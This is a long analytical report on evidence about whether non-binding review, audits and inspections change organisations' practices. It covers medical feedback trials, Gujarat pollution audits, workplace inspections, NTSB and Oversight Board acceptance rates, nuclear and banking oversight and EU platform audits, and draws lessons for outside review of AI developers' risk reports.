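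Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes who each need a yearly foot examination, and 600 get one. The median improvement with feedback, 2.7 percentage points, would raise that to 627, but the results varied a lot. In a quarter of cases, feedback made no difference or practice got worse. In another quarter, the gain was at least 8.6 points, or 86 more patients. When Cochrane averaged the results and gave larger trials more weight, the improvement was 6.2 points.

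Some of this gain may not come from the feedback. More than half of the groups in the trials also received some form of teaching, and about one in seven received reminders. The effect tended to be larger in trials that included more of these extras. Cochrane also judged that 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

The median has fallen with each edition for which figures are available. It was 7 points in 2003, according to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, and 4.3 points in a later edition with 140 trials, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. Doctors in the comparison groups may now get more feedback from other sources, which would shrink the measured benefit, but the medians can't show whether this explains the fall.

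These are changes in practice. Twenty-seven extra foot examinations will prevent amputations only if some of the patients examined have a problem that the examiner notices and someone treats.

### Which kinds of feedback work best

Cochrane found larger effects where performance was poor to begin with. A clinic that already examines 95% of its patients has little room to improve, and the same is probably true of a developer that already tests its models thoroughly.

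Feedback also seemed to work better when it was about one person's work rather than a team's, and when a respected colleague was involved. Discussing the results as well as sending them in writing helped, as did including a plan with specific advice. Comparing doctors with the best performers was linked to larger effects, but comparing them with the average was not. For an AI developer, this would favour giving the team that ran a three-day test a detailed plan for a longer one, and showing it how the most careful competitor had done the same job, over sending the company a general letter.

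The earlier edition linked feedback given more than once to larger effects, but the latest edition links it to smaller ones, which Cochrane calls contrary to expectations. This is evidence against the idea that regular reviews have a cumulative effect. Simmons and Creamer, however, concluded that reviews under the torture convention worked because they were repeated.

Neither result is conclusive, because researchers randomly assigned doctors to receive feedback but chose whether to give it once or every month. Comparisons between trials can therefore be distorted by selection effects. For example, researchers may have planned monthly feedback for habits they expected to be hard to change. A doctor who gets the same chart every month may also stop reading it, which is less likely with a detailed review every few years. The medical trials are good evidence that non-binding feedback can change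 practice a little, but weak evidence about how often to give it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and recommends improvements. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Before the trial, auditors and factory owners said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). This was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

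Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. At those factories:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit
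- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements
- in the second year, the auditors whose figures were closest to the engineers' earned more.

To check how honestly the ordinary auditors reported, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the other factories. The auditors reported boiler dust above the legal limit at 7% of factories, while the engineers found it at 59%. The auditors also placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low, but the engineers found only 19% there.

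The new arrangement made the audits much more honest. It also reduced pollution, but the two changes were very different in size.

| Outcome | Factories under the old rules | Factories under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Readings truly within the limit, about six months after the last audit | 57 in 100 | 60 in 100 (the difference could be chance) |
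| Average pollution, about six months after the last audit | Comparison group | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Some audit firms worked for both groups of factories at once, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. They therefore knew how to measure smoke, but under the old rules they had no reason to report it accurately. This counts against the managerial view that organisations mostly fall short because they don't know what to do or lack the means.

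The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the bonus itself was not randomly assigned. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If the state assigns auditors but lets their fee fall below the cost of the work, they will still skip measurements. If it pays them well but never checks their work, they can still invent the figures.

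Developers will be able to choose and pay California's voluntary verifiers, much as industrial plants chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old system. State officials have suggested assigning the verifiers instead, but that would be only one of the four changes tested in Gujarat. Random assignment every year might also suit AI poorly. Duflo and colleagues point out that if auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, it may be better to assign them for several years.

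### From honest audits to less pollution

The fall in pollution came mostly from water, and air pollution hardly changed. Water pollutants fell by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste uses up as it breaks down in a river, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the limit of 30. The average level at factories whose waste water got no further treatment was 191 milligrams per litre.

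A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the overall fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same factories had poor records and were dirty on other measures.

The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest factories, so pollution fell while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the regulator's files. When an inspector found a factory at up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit, so the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

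This suggests that truthful information did little by itself. Auditors also became more honest about factories slightly over the limit, yet those factories seem to have polluted as much as before. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the estimates for each level of pollution are imprecise and very dirty factories may also have had the cheapest improvements available. Still, a reviewer who makes an AI developer's report more accurate shouldn't expect the developer to become safer unless a bad report has consequences. For a developer, the consequence could be losing a customer rather than having its power cut off, but the trial didn't test the effect of losing customers.

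After the trial, the regulator set about changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, an organisation that helped to fund it.

### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

Workplace safety inspections in the United States combine expert feedback with enforcement. Inspectors examine a site, discuss the employer's safety programme and offer advice, but they can also start a process that ends in a fine.

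*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of sales or jobs.

The study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers didn't have the full list from which the inspectors had drawn their random sample, so they had to put together the comparison group themselves. For that reason, the US Department of Labor classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its evidence as moderate, but noted that the two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections.

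The same three researchers later studied workplace inspections assigned by a real lottery. Each year the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required tens of thousands of employers in hazardous industries to report their injuries, and it used the reports to list the most dangerous workplaces. When a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, a computer picked some at random. Every employer in the lottery had already sent in a self-report, so the trial tested the effect of adding an inspection to self-reporting.

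Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces. Those randomly selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

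But by the fourth year after the lottery, inspectors had visited only 78% of the workplaces that the computer picked, and had also visited 28% of the others, according to the appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, by Johnson, Levine and Toffel. If an inspection cut injuries by 10%, the average cut would have been 7.8% in the first group and 2.8% in the second, a difference of only 5 percentage points. In the published article, Johnson and colleagues (2023) estimate that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries, or 2.4 fewer, over five years, which is close to the California result. The 3% figure has the advantage that the researchers committed to that calculation in advance.

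Employers supplied the injury figures in the federal trial, so they could have hidden some injuries to avoid another visit. The researchers focused on injuries that kept people off work, which are harder to hide, and OSHA checked a random sample of employers' records and imposed large fines for false ones. AI developers' reports have no comparable check.

### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

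A regulator's power to punish doesn't guarantee much improvement in compliance. Alongside the auditor trial, the same team arranged for randomly chosen factories in Gujarat to get twice as many visits from the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that these factories complied only slightly more often than the others.

Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times. In a model that the researchers fitted to the results, visits that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. Johnson and colleagues similarly calculate from American data that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as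 many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good.

The figures on targeting come from models rather than from the lotteries, but they are plausible. They suggest that a review body with five scientists and a dozen long reports should concentrate on the claims most likely to be wrong, instead of dividing its time equally among chapters. It would first have to identify those claims, and a developer's own report may be a poor guide to them.

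### Orders against advice in Norway

A Norwegian trial compared binding inspection with non-binding advice by randomly assigning municipalities, which provide home care, to one of three groups. Labour inspectors visited the first group, checked whether the care services complied with the law and ordered them to correct serious breaches. The second group sent managers and staff to a half-day workshop, where they presented problems at their workplace and inspectors advised them. The third group received neither.

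The workshop was a small reporting cycle with non-binding feedback but no follow-up.

Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues (2022) asked managers afterwards whether they had recently made improvements or planned to (*Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk*).

| Group | Had made or planned improvements | Improvements included identifying hazards |
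|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 35 of 36 managers (97%) | 27 of 36 |
| Workshop | 28 of 36 managers (78%) | 19 of 36 |
| Neither | 42 of 52 managers (81%) | 20 of 52 |

Only the inspected managers clearly did more than managers who got neither an inspection nor a workshop. Participants rated the workshops almost as useful as the inspections (3.9 compared with 4.1 out of 5), so they weren't ignoring advice they thought was bad. A review body that asked developers whether its comments had been useful could easily get favourable answers without changing what developers do.

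The workshop may have had a small effect that the trial missed. Because 81% of the comparison group already reported improvements, the workshop group had little room to do better, and its lead on identifying hazards could be real. The inspections and workshops also differed in format as well as legal force. Inspectors went to the care service's offices and worked through a checklist, while several services shared each workshop. Inspected managers would also be expected to plan changes, because inspectors found breaches in 28 of the 29 municipalities they visited and issued orders in all 28. The managers' answers don't show whether the changes were any good.

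*Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) measured harm in the same trial. Neither inspections nor workshops had a statistically significant effect on employees' health or on doctor-certified sick leave over the next 18 months, although managers reported a change in practice after inspections.

This doesn't prove that the inspections were useless. The pandemic arrived within a year of them and put care workers under unusual strain. Only 42% of employees answered the first health questionnaire, and 65% of those had dropped out by the end. The groups were also poorly matched at the start, when 28% of the comparison group had recently taken sick leave for the conditions in question, compared with 18% of the inspection group. Garshol and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but randomisation protects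 against bias much less when many people can decline to take part.

### Too few developers for an ordinary trial

None of these trials involved AI developers, and similar trials with developers would be difficult to run. Suppose six large developers agreed to take part and three were chosen by lottery for expert review. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so even if review had no effect, all three reviewed developers would do better than all the others one time in twenty. A trial of this size would not detect an improvement as small as the median in the medical trials.

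The researchers in those trials also had outcomes they could measure. A second engineer can measure the smoke from the same chimney ten days later and compare the figures. Outsiders could similarly repeat a random fifth of a developer's safety tests, which would catch false results and some careless ones, but they couldn't check a judgement such as "the overall risk is low" by measuring it again. Harm would be even harder to use as an outcome. Serious injuries are common in dangerous workplaces, yet a lottery among more than 13,000 of those workplaces gave a borderline result, and nobody could run a trial that depended on AI catastrophes occurring.

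A review body could instead randomise within each company. If its experts doubted 40 claims in a developer's risk report, they could send comments on 20 chosen at random, then check in the next reporting cycle how many claims in each half the developer had tested again. This would measure a change in practice, with enough cases to detect a fairly large effect. But the experts would have to withhold 20 possible mistakes from the developer for several months, which would be hard to defend if one of them concerned a serious danger. The developer might also apply a comment about one test to all the others, which would make the comments look less useful than they were. And because all 40 claims would come from a mandatory report, the trial could measure the effect of the comments but not of the duty to report.

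## Track records of bodies whose advice does not bind

There are too few AI developers for a large randomised trial, but advisory bodies in other fields have tracked what happens to their advice for decades. They often summarise the results as an acceptance rate, which depends heavily on who does the counting and what they count as success. Even a carefully calculated rate doesn't show that the advice caused the changes that followed.

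### How an acceptance rate is built

Suppose a review body has made 100 recommendations to a company. The company has fully adopted 30 and partly adopted 20. It is still working on 15 and was already doing 10 when the body recommended them. It has refused 15 and hasn't decided about the other 10.

| What counts as success | Out of | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | All 100 | 30% |
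| Full or partial adoption | All 100 | 50% |
| Full or partial adoption | The 65 that the company has adopted or refused | 77% |
| Adoption, work in progress or existing practice | All 100 | 75% |

All four rates are correct, but a reader who sees only "75%" will probably assume that the company did three-quarters of what the reviewers asked for. The advice may not have caused all 50 changes the company made. If a new law would have forced the company to make 12 of them anyway, the advice caused at most 38.

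A body's adoption rate also depends on who decides whether a recommendation has been adopted. A company that made a small change has an interest in counting the recommendation as adopted, and reviewers also have an interest in a high rate. A body that asks a company to send its staff a memo will have a higher rate than one that asks it to postpone a product, though it may achieve much less. So a low rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, and a rate near 100% may mean that the body asked for little.

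### Accident investigators and the regulators they advise

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent American agency that investigates plane crashes, derailments and other transport accidents. It can't write safety rules or fine anyone for ignoring its advice. It sends its recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident, which may be a regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a company, a state or a trade association.

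The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* requires the Secretary of Transportation to tell the NTSB in writing within 90 days whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse. The Secretary must give a timetable for adopting a recommendation or reasons for refusing it. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free online database.

In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 procedure for handling NTSB recommendations. Its agencies must now answer urgent recommendations within 30 days and meet NTSB staff at least once a quarter. They must also tell the Secretary's policy office when they reach an impasse with the NTSB, including over the cost of a new regulation. An agency that won't adopt a recommendation must "identify barriers" to adopting it, whereas the statute uses the word "refuse". The number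 of refusals counted in the agencies' letters might therefore fall after July 2026 even if the agencies turn down just as much advice.

The NTSB decides for itself whether a reply is good enough. It keeps a recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up, and NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen statuses. A few of them matter most for the acceptance rate:

| Status | When the NTSB uses it |
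|---|---|
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the NTSB asked |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient has met the objective in another way |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees, and the NTSB thinks further discussion is pointless |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the NTSB that it was wrong, was already complying, or was the wrong organisation to ask |
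| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation includes the necessary parts of the old one |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB wants it to think again |

The NTSB closes a recommendation as "reconsidered" if the recipient was already complying, so it doesn't count existing practice as a result of its advice. It uses the same status when a recipient convinces it that the advice was a mistake.

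### Two acceptance rates from the same year

When the NTSB had issued just over 12,100 recommendations, it put its success rate since 1967 at almost 82%, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*. The total has since passed 13,000. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* doesn't update that rate, but it lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 and 12 closed as unacceptable, or 90% acceptable.

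At the end of 2025, however, 197 NTSB recommendations to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with a response the NTSB considered unacceptable, meaning it had not given up on them.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Open, unacceptable response | Rate among closed | Rate including open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA (aviation) | 9 | 6 | 60 | 60% | 12% |
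| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 | 100% | 7% |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 | 100% | 12% |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 | 90% | 43% |
| All Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 | 84% | 15% |
| Everyone else | 77 | 5 | Not given | 94% | Not known |

The highway safety agency has a perfect record if we count only closed recommendations, and the worst record in the table if we include open ones. Neither figure is fair. The first leaves out every ongoing dispute, and the second is too harsh because it compares one year's successes with a backlog built up over many years. It would be better to take all the recommendations issued in one year, such as 2015, and check what had happened to each ten years later.

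*Up in the Air*, an investigation by InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism at Indiana University, covered 1,396 aviation recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of them because the FAA's response was unacceptable or a newer recommendation had replaced them. This share could overstate refusals, since the FAA may have adopted the newer version of a replaced recommendation, but it also leaves out disputes that are still open.

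Even the number of recommendations is uncertain. The NTSB's annual report gives the number issued in 2025 as 131 in one place and 302 in another, probably because a recommendation to several recipients can count once or several times. After a gas explosion at a Pennsylvania chocolate factory, for instance, the NTSB sent one recommendation to all 50 states. If every state followed it, counting each state separately would give 50 successes instead of one.

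### When the recipient says the job is done

Since 2024 the NTSB has had to explain to Congress each time it closes a recommendation to the department or the Coast Guard because the response was unacceptable. The seven explanations for 2025 are a useful test of self-grading because they give both the recipient's account and the NTSB's. In six of them, the recipient maintained that it had already dealt with the problem.

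The NTSB had asked the FAA, for example, to tell its inspectors about an accident and to stress the existing guidance on airlines going through a merger, bankruptcy or other upheaval. The FAA replied that it had described the accident in a daily bulletin to all staff, but the NTSB found that the bulletin had gone out before the recommendation and didn't stress the guidance. The Coast Guard said it had brought its testing of civilian staff after accidents into line with federal rules, but the NTSB found that the new policy covered drugs and not alcohol.

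If the recipients had graded their own responses, 42 of the 43 recommendations closed for this group would have counted as adopted, a rate of 98% instead of 84%. The recipients weren't necessarily dishonest, since some of these disputes are about whether a different measure achieves the same aim, and the FAA may sometimes be right. But someone who read only the FAA's letters would overestimate how often it followed the advice.

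The rate among everyone else is 94%, even though § 1135 doesn't require companies or trade associations to reply. The most likely explanation is that the NTSB asks them for easier things. After a fire on a dinner cruise ship in Boston, it asked an association of passenger vessel operators to tell its members what had happened, and the association did. The NTSB often asks regulators to write a new rule, which takes years and imposes costs on an industry. A company that has just had a fatal accident also has strong reasons to make changes even without advice.

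### Eighteen years of advice about collision warnings

One of the NTSB's long-running disputes with the FAA is about equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Aircraft with *ADS-B Out* broadcast their positions, and *ADS-B In* receives those broadcasts and shows pilots where the other aircraft are. The NTSB has urged wider use of ADS-B In since 2008, but the FAA has not required it (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, 2026).

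On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once. The board's final report a year later made 50 more recommendations, which again covered ADS-B In, a technology that lets pilots see the positions of nearby aircraft.

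This time the NTSB took its case to Congress, where the House and Senate had competing bills. In February 2026 it published a comparison of the bills with its own advice, objecting that the House's bill, the ALERT Act, required most civil aircraft to be able to receive the signals only when flying in the airspace around busier airports. A month later the House committee revised the bill, and the NTSB (2026) confirmed that the new version would address its recommendations once the agencies had carried it out. The timing suggests that the criticism helped, although bereaved families, pilots and senators were also pressing for the change.

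Congress then left for its summer recess without passing a final bill. Six months after the final report, the NTSB complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the safety gaps behind the collision. Leaders of the transport committees in both chambers announced an agreement in principle on 17 November, but it is not yet law. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry ADS-B In. Negotiators had not settled the rules for military aircraft, although one of the two aircraft in the collision was military.

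If the bill passes, the NTSB will eventually be able to close the recommendation as acceptable. It will then count the same in the acceptance rate as the memo about the dinner cruise, even though it took 18 years and a disaster. Judging advice by whether the recipient takes it also misses cases where the advice persuades someone else. The NTSB failed to persuade the FAA but may still persuade Congress, partly because it never dropped the recommendation.

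The NTSB's definitions allow it to record a planned action as an acceptable response, so a reply can be acceptable long before anything changes. Two replies to the other recommendations could count as progress in this way while controllers went on handling the same number of aircraft. The Air Current reported that the FAA was considering whether too many flights arrive at the airport each hour, but would decide on any change only after an analysis in 2027. The Transportation Department's inspector general agreed to audit the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation.

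### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post. The Board began work in 2020 with academics, media veterans and campaigners as members. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations about Meta's general rules do not, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. The recommendations are therefore more like a review of an AI developer's report. Meta pays for the Board through a trust. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports, citing Reuters, that the latest contribution was $13 million.

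No law requires Meta to answer the Board's recommendations, but it has committed to doing so. It normally responds within 60 days and then publishes progress reports. These were quarterly until Meta and the Board agreed to switch to twice a year (Meta, 2025).

The Board, Meta and the press each summarise the record differently.

| Source | Recommendations | Share | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|---|
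| Oversight Board | 317 since 2021 | 74% | Implemented, in progress, or work that Meta reports it already does |
| Meta | 326 answered by the end of 2025 | 80% | Meta has committed to implementing them or to exploring whether it could |
| MediaPost | More than 300 from 2020 to 2025 | About 75% | "Implemented" |

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the first figure, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the second. Both are broader than an ordinary acceptance rate. The Board's figure includes unfinished work and things Meta was doing before the Board asked. Meta's is broader still, because it includes ideas whose feasibility the company is exploring and may later drop. MediaPost reduces a category that mixes three things to a single word, which shows how such figures lose detail when they are repeated.

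The Oversight Board has tried to be stricter. In an early report, it graded how comprehensive Meta's replies were separately from whether published information showed that Meta had carried out the advice. It now often states in the recommendation what evidence would satisfy it. Anyone can then check Meta's claim against a test the Board set in advance, which most advisory bodies don't offer.

### Complete, but only in part

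The appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 gives each recommendation two labels. One describes how much of the advice Meta has agreed to implement, and the other describes how far the work has progressed. A recommendation can therefore be both "implementing in part" and "complete", which means Meta has done as much as it intends to.

In that period, Meta marked eight transparency recommendations as complete, all of which it was implementing only in part. The Board had attached an explicit test to four of them, and Meta's account doesn't describe passing any of those tests.

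Two of these tests concerned the Meta Content Library, a tool that lets researchers study public posts. It replaced CrowdTangle, which many researchers and journalists had relied on. The Board wanted a survey in which at least 75% of users believed they could reasonably continue or start public-interest research with the new tool. Meta replied that it had kept talking to users, added features and published a log of changes, but it mentioned no survey. The Board also asked for a list of everyone who previously had access to CrowdTangle, with evidence that at least 75% of them had been able to join the new library within three weeks. Meta declined to share the list for privacy reasons, described its improved application process and closed the item.

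A company may have good reason to protect users' names, and researchers will probably welcome the improvements to the tool, which are a change in practice. But the Board asked for something else, and readers can't tell that from the summary figures.

The same appendix has a clear case of changes that would have come anyway. The Board had asked Meta to publish how many accounts it restricts in each country and why, and how many government requests it receives to remove posts that break Meta's own rules. Meta considers both recommendations complete, mostly because it publishes such figures in its reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. That law requires large platforms to report in detail on how they moderate content, so Meta would have had to produce much of this information even without the Board. The Board also had users outside Europe in mind, and they got less information.

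There is better evidence that the Oversight Board has influenced Meta's notices to users. Meta is supposed to tell users when it removes their posts after a government complains that the posts break local law. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta's own summary, credits the Board's guidance with more specific notices and reports that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year. These figures measure what Meta did as well as what it published, but Meta supplied them and there is no comparison group. The Board also credits its advice with Meta's decision to start labelling posts created or altered by AI. Competitors and regulators were pushing in the same direction at the time, so the Board's influence on that decision is hard to estimate.

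### Nuclear safety, among states and among companies

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996, states with nuclear power plants report on how they keep those plants safe. The process resembles that of the UN human rights committees, except that the other member states review the reports. They send written questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting, which the convention requires at least every three years. At the meeting, they can identify challenges for a country to work on before its next report. Most national reports are public, but the discussion is confidential, and a country faces no penalty for ignoring its peers.

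Japan's case shows how little these reviews can achieve. The convention requires a country to separate its nuclear regulator effectively from any body that promotes nuclear power. Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted it, and remained there through four review meetings between 1999 and 2008. Japan repeatedly defended this arrangement in the reviews, and continued to defend it until the Fukushima disaster in 2011. It created an independent regulator the following year.

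After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to hold old plants as well as new ones to a stronger standard for preventing long-term contamination. Other parties, including the United States and Russia, opposed the amendment. In 2015 the parties instead adopted a non-binding declaration of similar principles and agreed to address them in their national reports. The pandemic also disrupted the regular review schedule, and the parties merged two review meetings into one in 2023, six years after the previous one.

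American power companies have a much more intrusive system. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, partly because they realised that one bad operator could ruin the whole industry. About every two years, INPO sends a team, including some people from other power companies, to inspect each plant and watch people work. The team gives the plant a rating and a list of weaknesses, and the company has to say what it will do about them.

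The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't shut a plant or fine its owner, and it keeps its reports from the public. But it presents its plant ratings at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives, so they all learn which plants are doing poorly. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A poor rating therefore costs the company money and lowers its chief executive's standing among peers, whose opinion probably matters more to the executive than a stranger's.

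The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting much improvement. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's private advice became much more persuasive once the regulator had shown that ignoring it could lead to a shutdown.

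Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became far rarer in the decades after the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and plant owners had a growing financial interest in avoiding interruptions. All American nuclear plants belong to INPO, so there are no similar non-member plants to compare them with. Its reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often plants accept its recommendations.

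### Banks that must plan for their own failure

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large American banks to write *living wills*, plans for winding themselves up in bankruptcy without damaging the rest of the economy. In this self-report, a bank describes its structure and explains why its plan would work. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) read the plans, send the banks written feedback, and publish that feedback.

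The regulators grade their criticisms at two levels. A *deficiency* is a weakness that could undermine the feasibility of the plan, and both agencies must agree that it exists. The bank then has a deadline to correct it. If the bank fails to do so, the agencies can impose tougher capital requirements or restrict its growth, and after two more years they can order it to sell parts of its business. A *shortcoming* is a less serious weakness that still raises questions about the plan. It carries no immediate penalty, but if the bank doesn't correct it, the agencies may treat it as a deficiency in the next round.

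A shortcoming is therefore close to non-binding advice, while a deficiency is close to an order. The banks' record shows roughly how much this matters. In August 2014 the agencies told eleven large banks that their plans relied on unrealistic assumptions and that the banks needed simpler structures. The FDIC considered the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve didn't join that finding, so the finding had no legal consequences beyond a warning about the next round.

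Most of the American banks in that group still had serious problems in their next plans, submitted in 2015. In April 2016 the agencies agreed that five banks' plans were deficient and gave the banks until October to correct them. Four of the five (Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase and State Street) had been among the eleven in 2014, and all four met the new deadline. Wells Fargo, the fifth, missed it, and in December the agencies barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank companies. It corrected the remaining faults by the following April.

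Those four banks had failed to satisfy the regulators in the year or so after the warning, but did so within six months of the formal finding. The threat of sanctions is the most obvious explanation, but the 2016 letters were also more specific, and the banks had been working on the problems in the meantime, so both could also have contributed.

In the next four rounds, covering plans from 2017 to 2023, the agencies found no joint deficiency at the eight most important American banks, but they found shortcomings at four banks, then six, then one, then four. These counts don't show whether the plans got better or worse, because the agencies concentrated on different subjects each time. In the 2023 plans, for instance, all four banks with shortcomings had trouble showing how they would unwind their derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets.

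Banks changed their practices as well as their documents. They closed or merged subsidiaries, moved cash to the units that would need it in a crisis, and altered contracts so that trading partners couldn't all cancel at the first sign of trouble. It is unknown whether these changes would reduce harm, because none of the eight banks has failed since the plans began.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

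The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer than any of these to combining self-reports, independent audits and a public reply. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess annually how their services could contribute to harms such as illegal content or risks to children, and take reasonable measures against them. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act.

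The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless it is entirely positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The platform then has a month to write an *audit implementation report* explaining how it will carry them out. It may reject a recommendation, but it must justify this and describe what it will do instead. Within three months of receiving the audit, it must publish the risk assessment, the audit and the implementation report, though it can redact confidential or sensitive parts.

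The first large group of audits came out in late November 2024, and a second round followed a year later. In the first round, several of the largest platforms received a negative overall opinion. An auditor has to give a negative overall opinion if a platform breaches even one obligation, so the result can sound worse than it is. It is also a poor measure of change, because a platform could correct nine faults out of ten and get the same verdict the next year.

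Counting individual faults is more informative but also has problems. The Act relies on words it doesn't define precisely, such as "reasonable" and "effective", and auditors have often measured platforms against the platforms' own definitions. Fewer faults in a later round could mean that the platform improved, or that it had learned to write definitions it could meet. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial there made their auditors more honest. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long a platform can keep the same auditor, but it doesn't assign auditors or pay them from a central fund.

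The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It first used this power in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The fine makes future audit findings harder to ignore. But the fine is poor evidence that audits lead to enforcement, because the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out.

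### Which features go with adoption

| Reviewer | Publicity | Duty to reply | Repetition | Sanction behind the advice | Signs of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Advice and replies public | By law, for the Transportation Department | After accidents; follow-up can last decades | None | Most closed advice adopted; 197 items in dispute |
| Oversight Board | Advice and replies public | Meta's own undertaking | Progress reports twice a year | None for recommendations | Some clear changes; many partial |
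| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Most reports public, discussion confidential | States must report and attend | About every three years | None | Weak where a government resists |
| INPO | Confidential | Expected of members | About every two years | Insurance costs, peers and, in the background, the regulator | Probably strong, but hard for outsiders to check |
| Living wills | Feedback public, plans partly public | By law | Every two years for the largest banks | Limits on business, if a deficiency remains | Strong for deficiencies |
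| Digital Services Act audits | Public, with redactions | By law, within a month | Yearly | Fines for breaching the Act | Too early to tell |

Organizations most clearly adopt advice when a specific criticism has a specific adverse consequence for them. The banks corrected their deficiencies within months, and INPO's advice to Peach Bottom had more effect after the regulator closed the plant. This fits the worked example in which a developer repaired a faulty filter only if concealing the fault was worse for it than making the repair.

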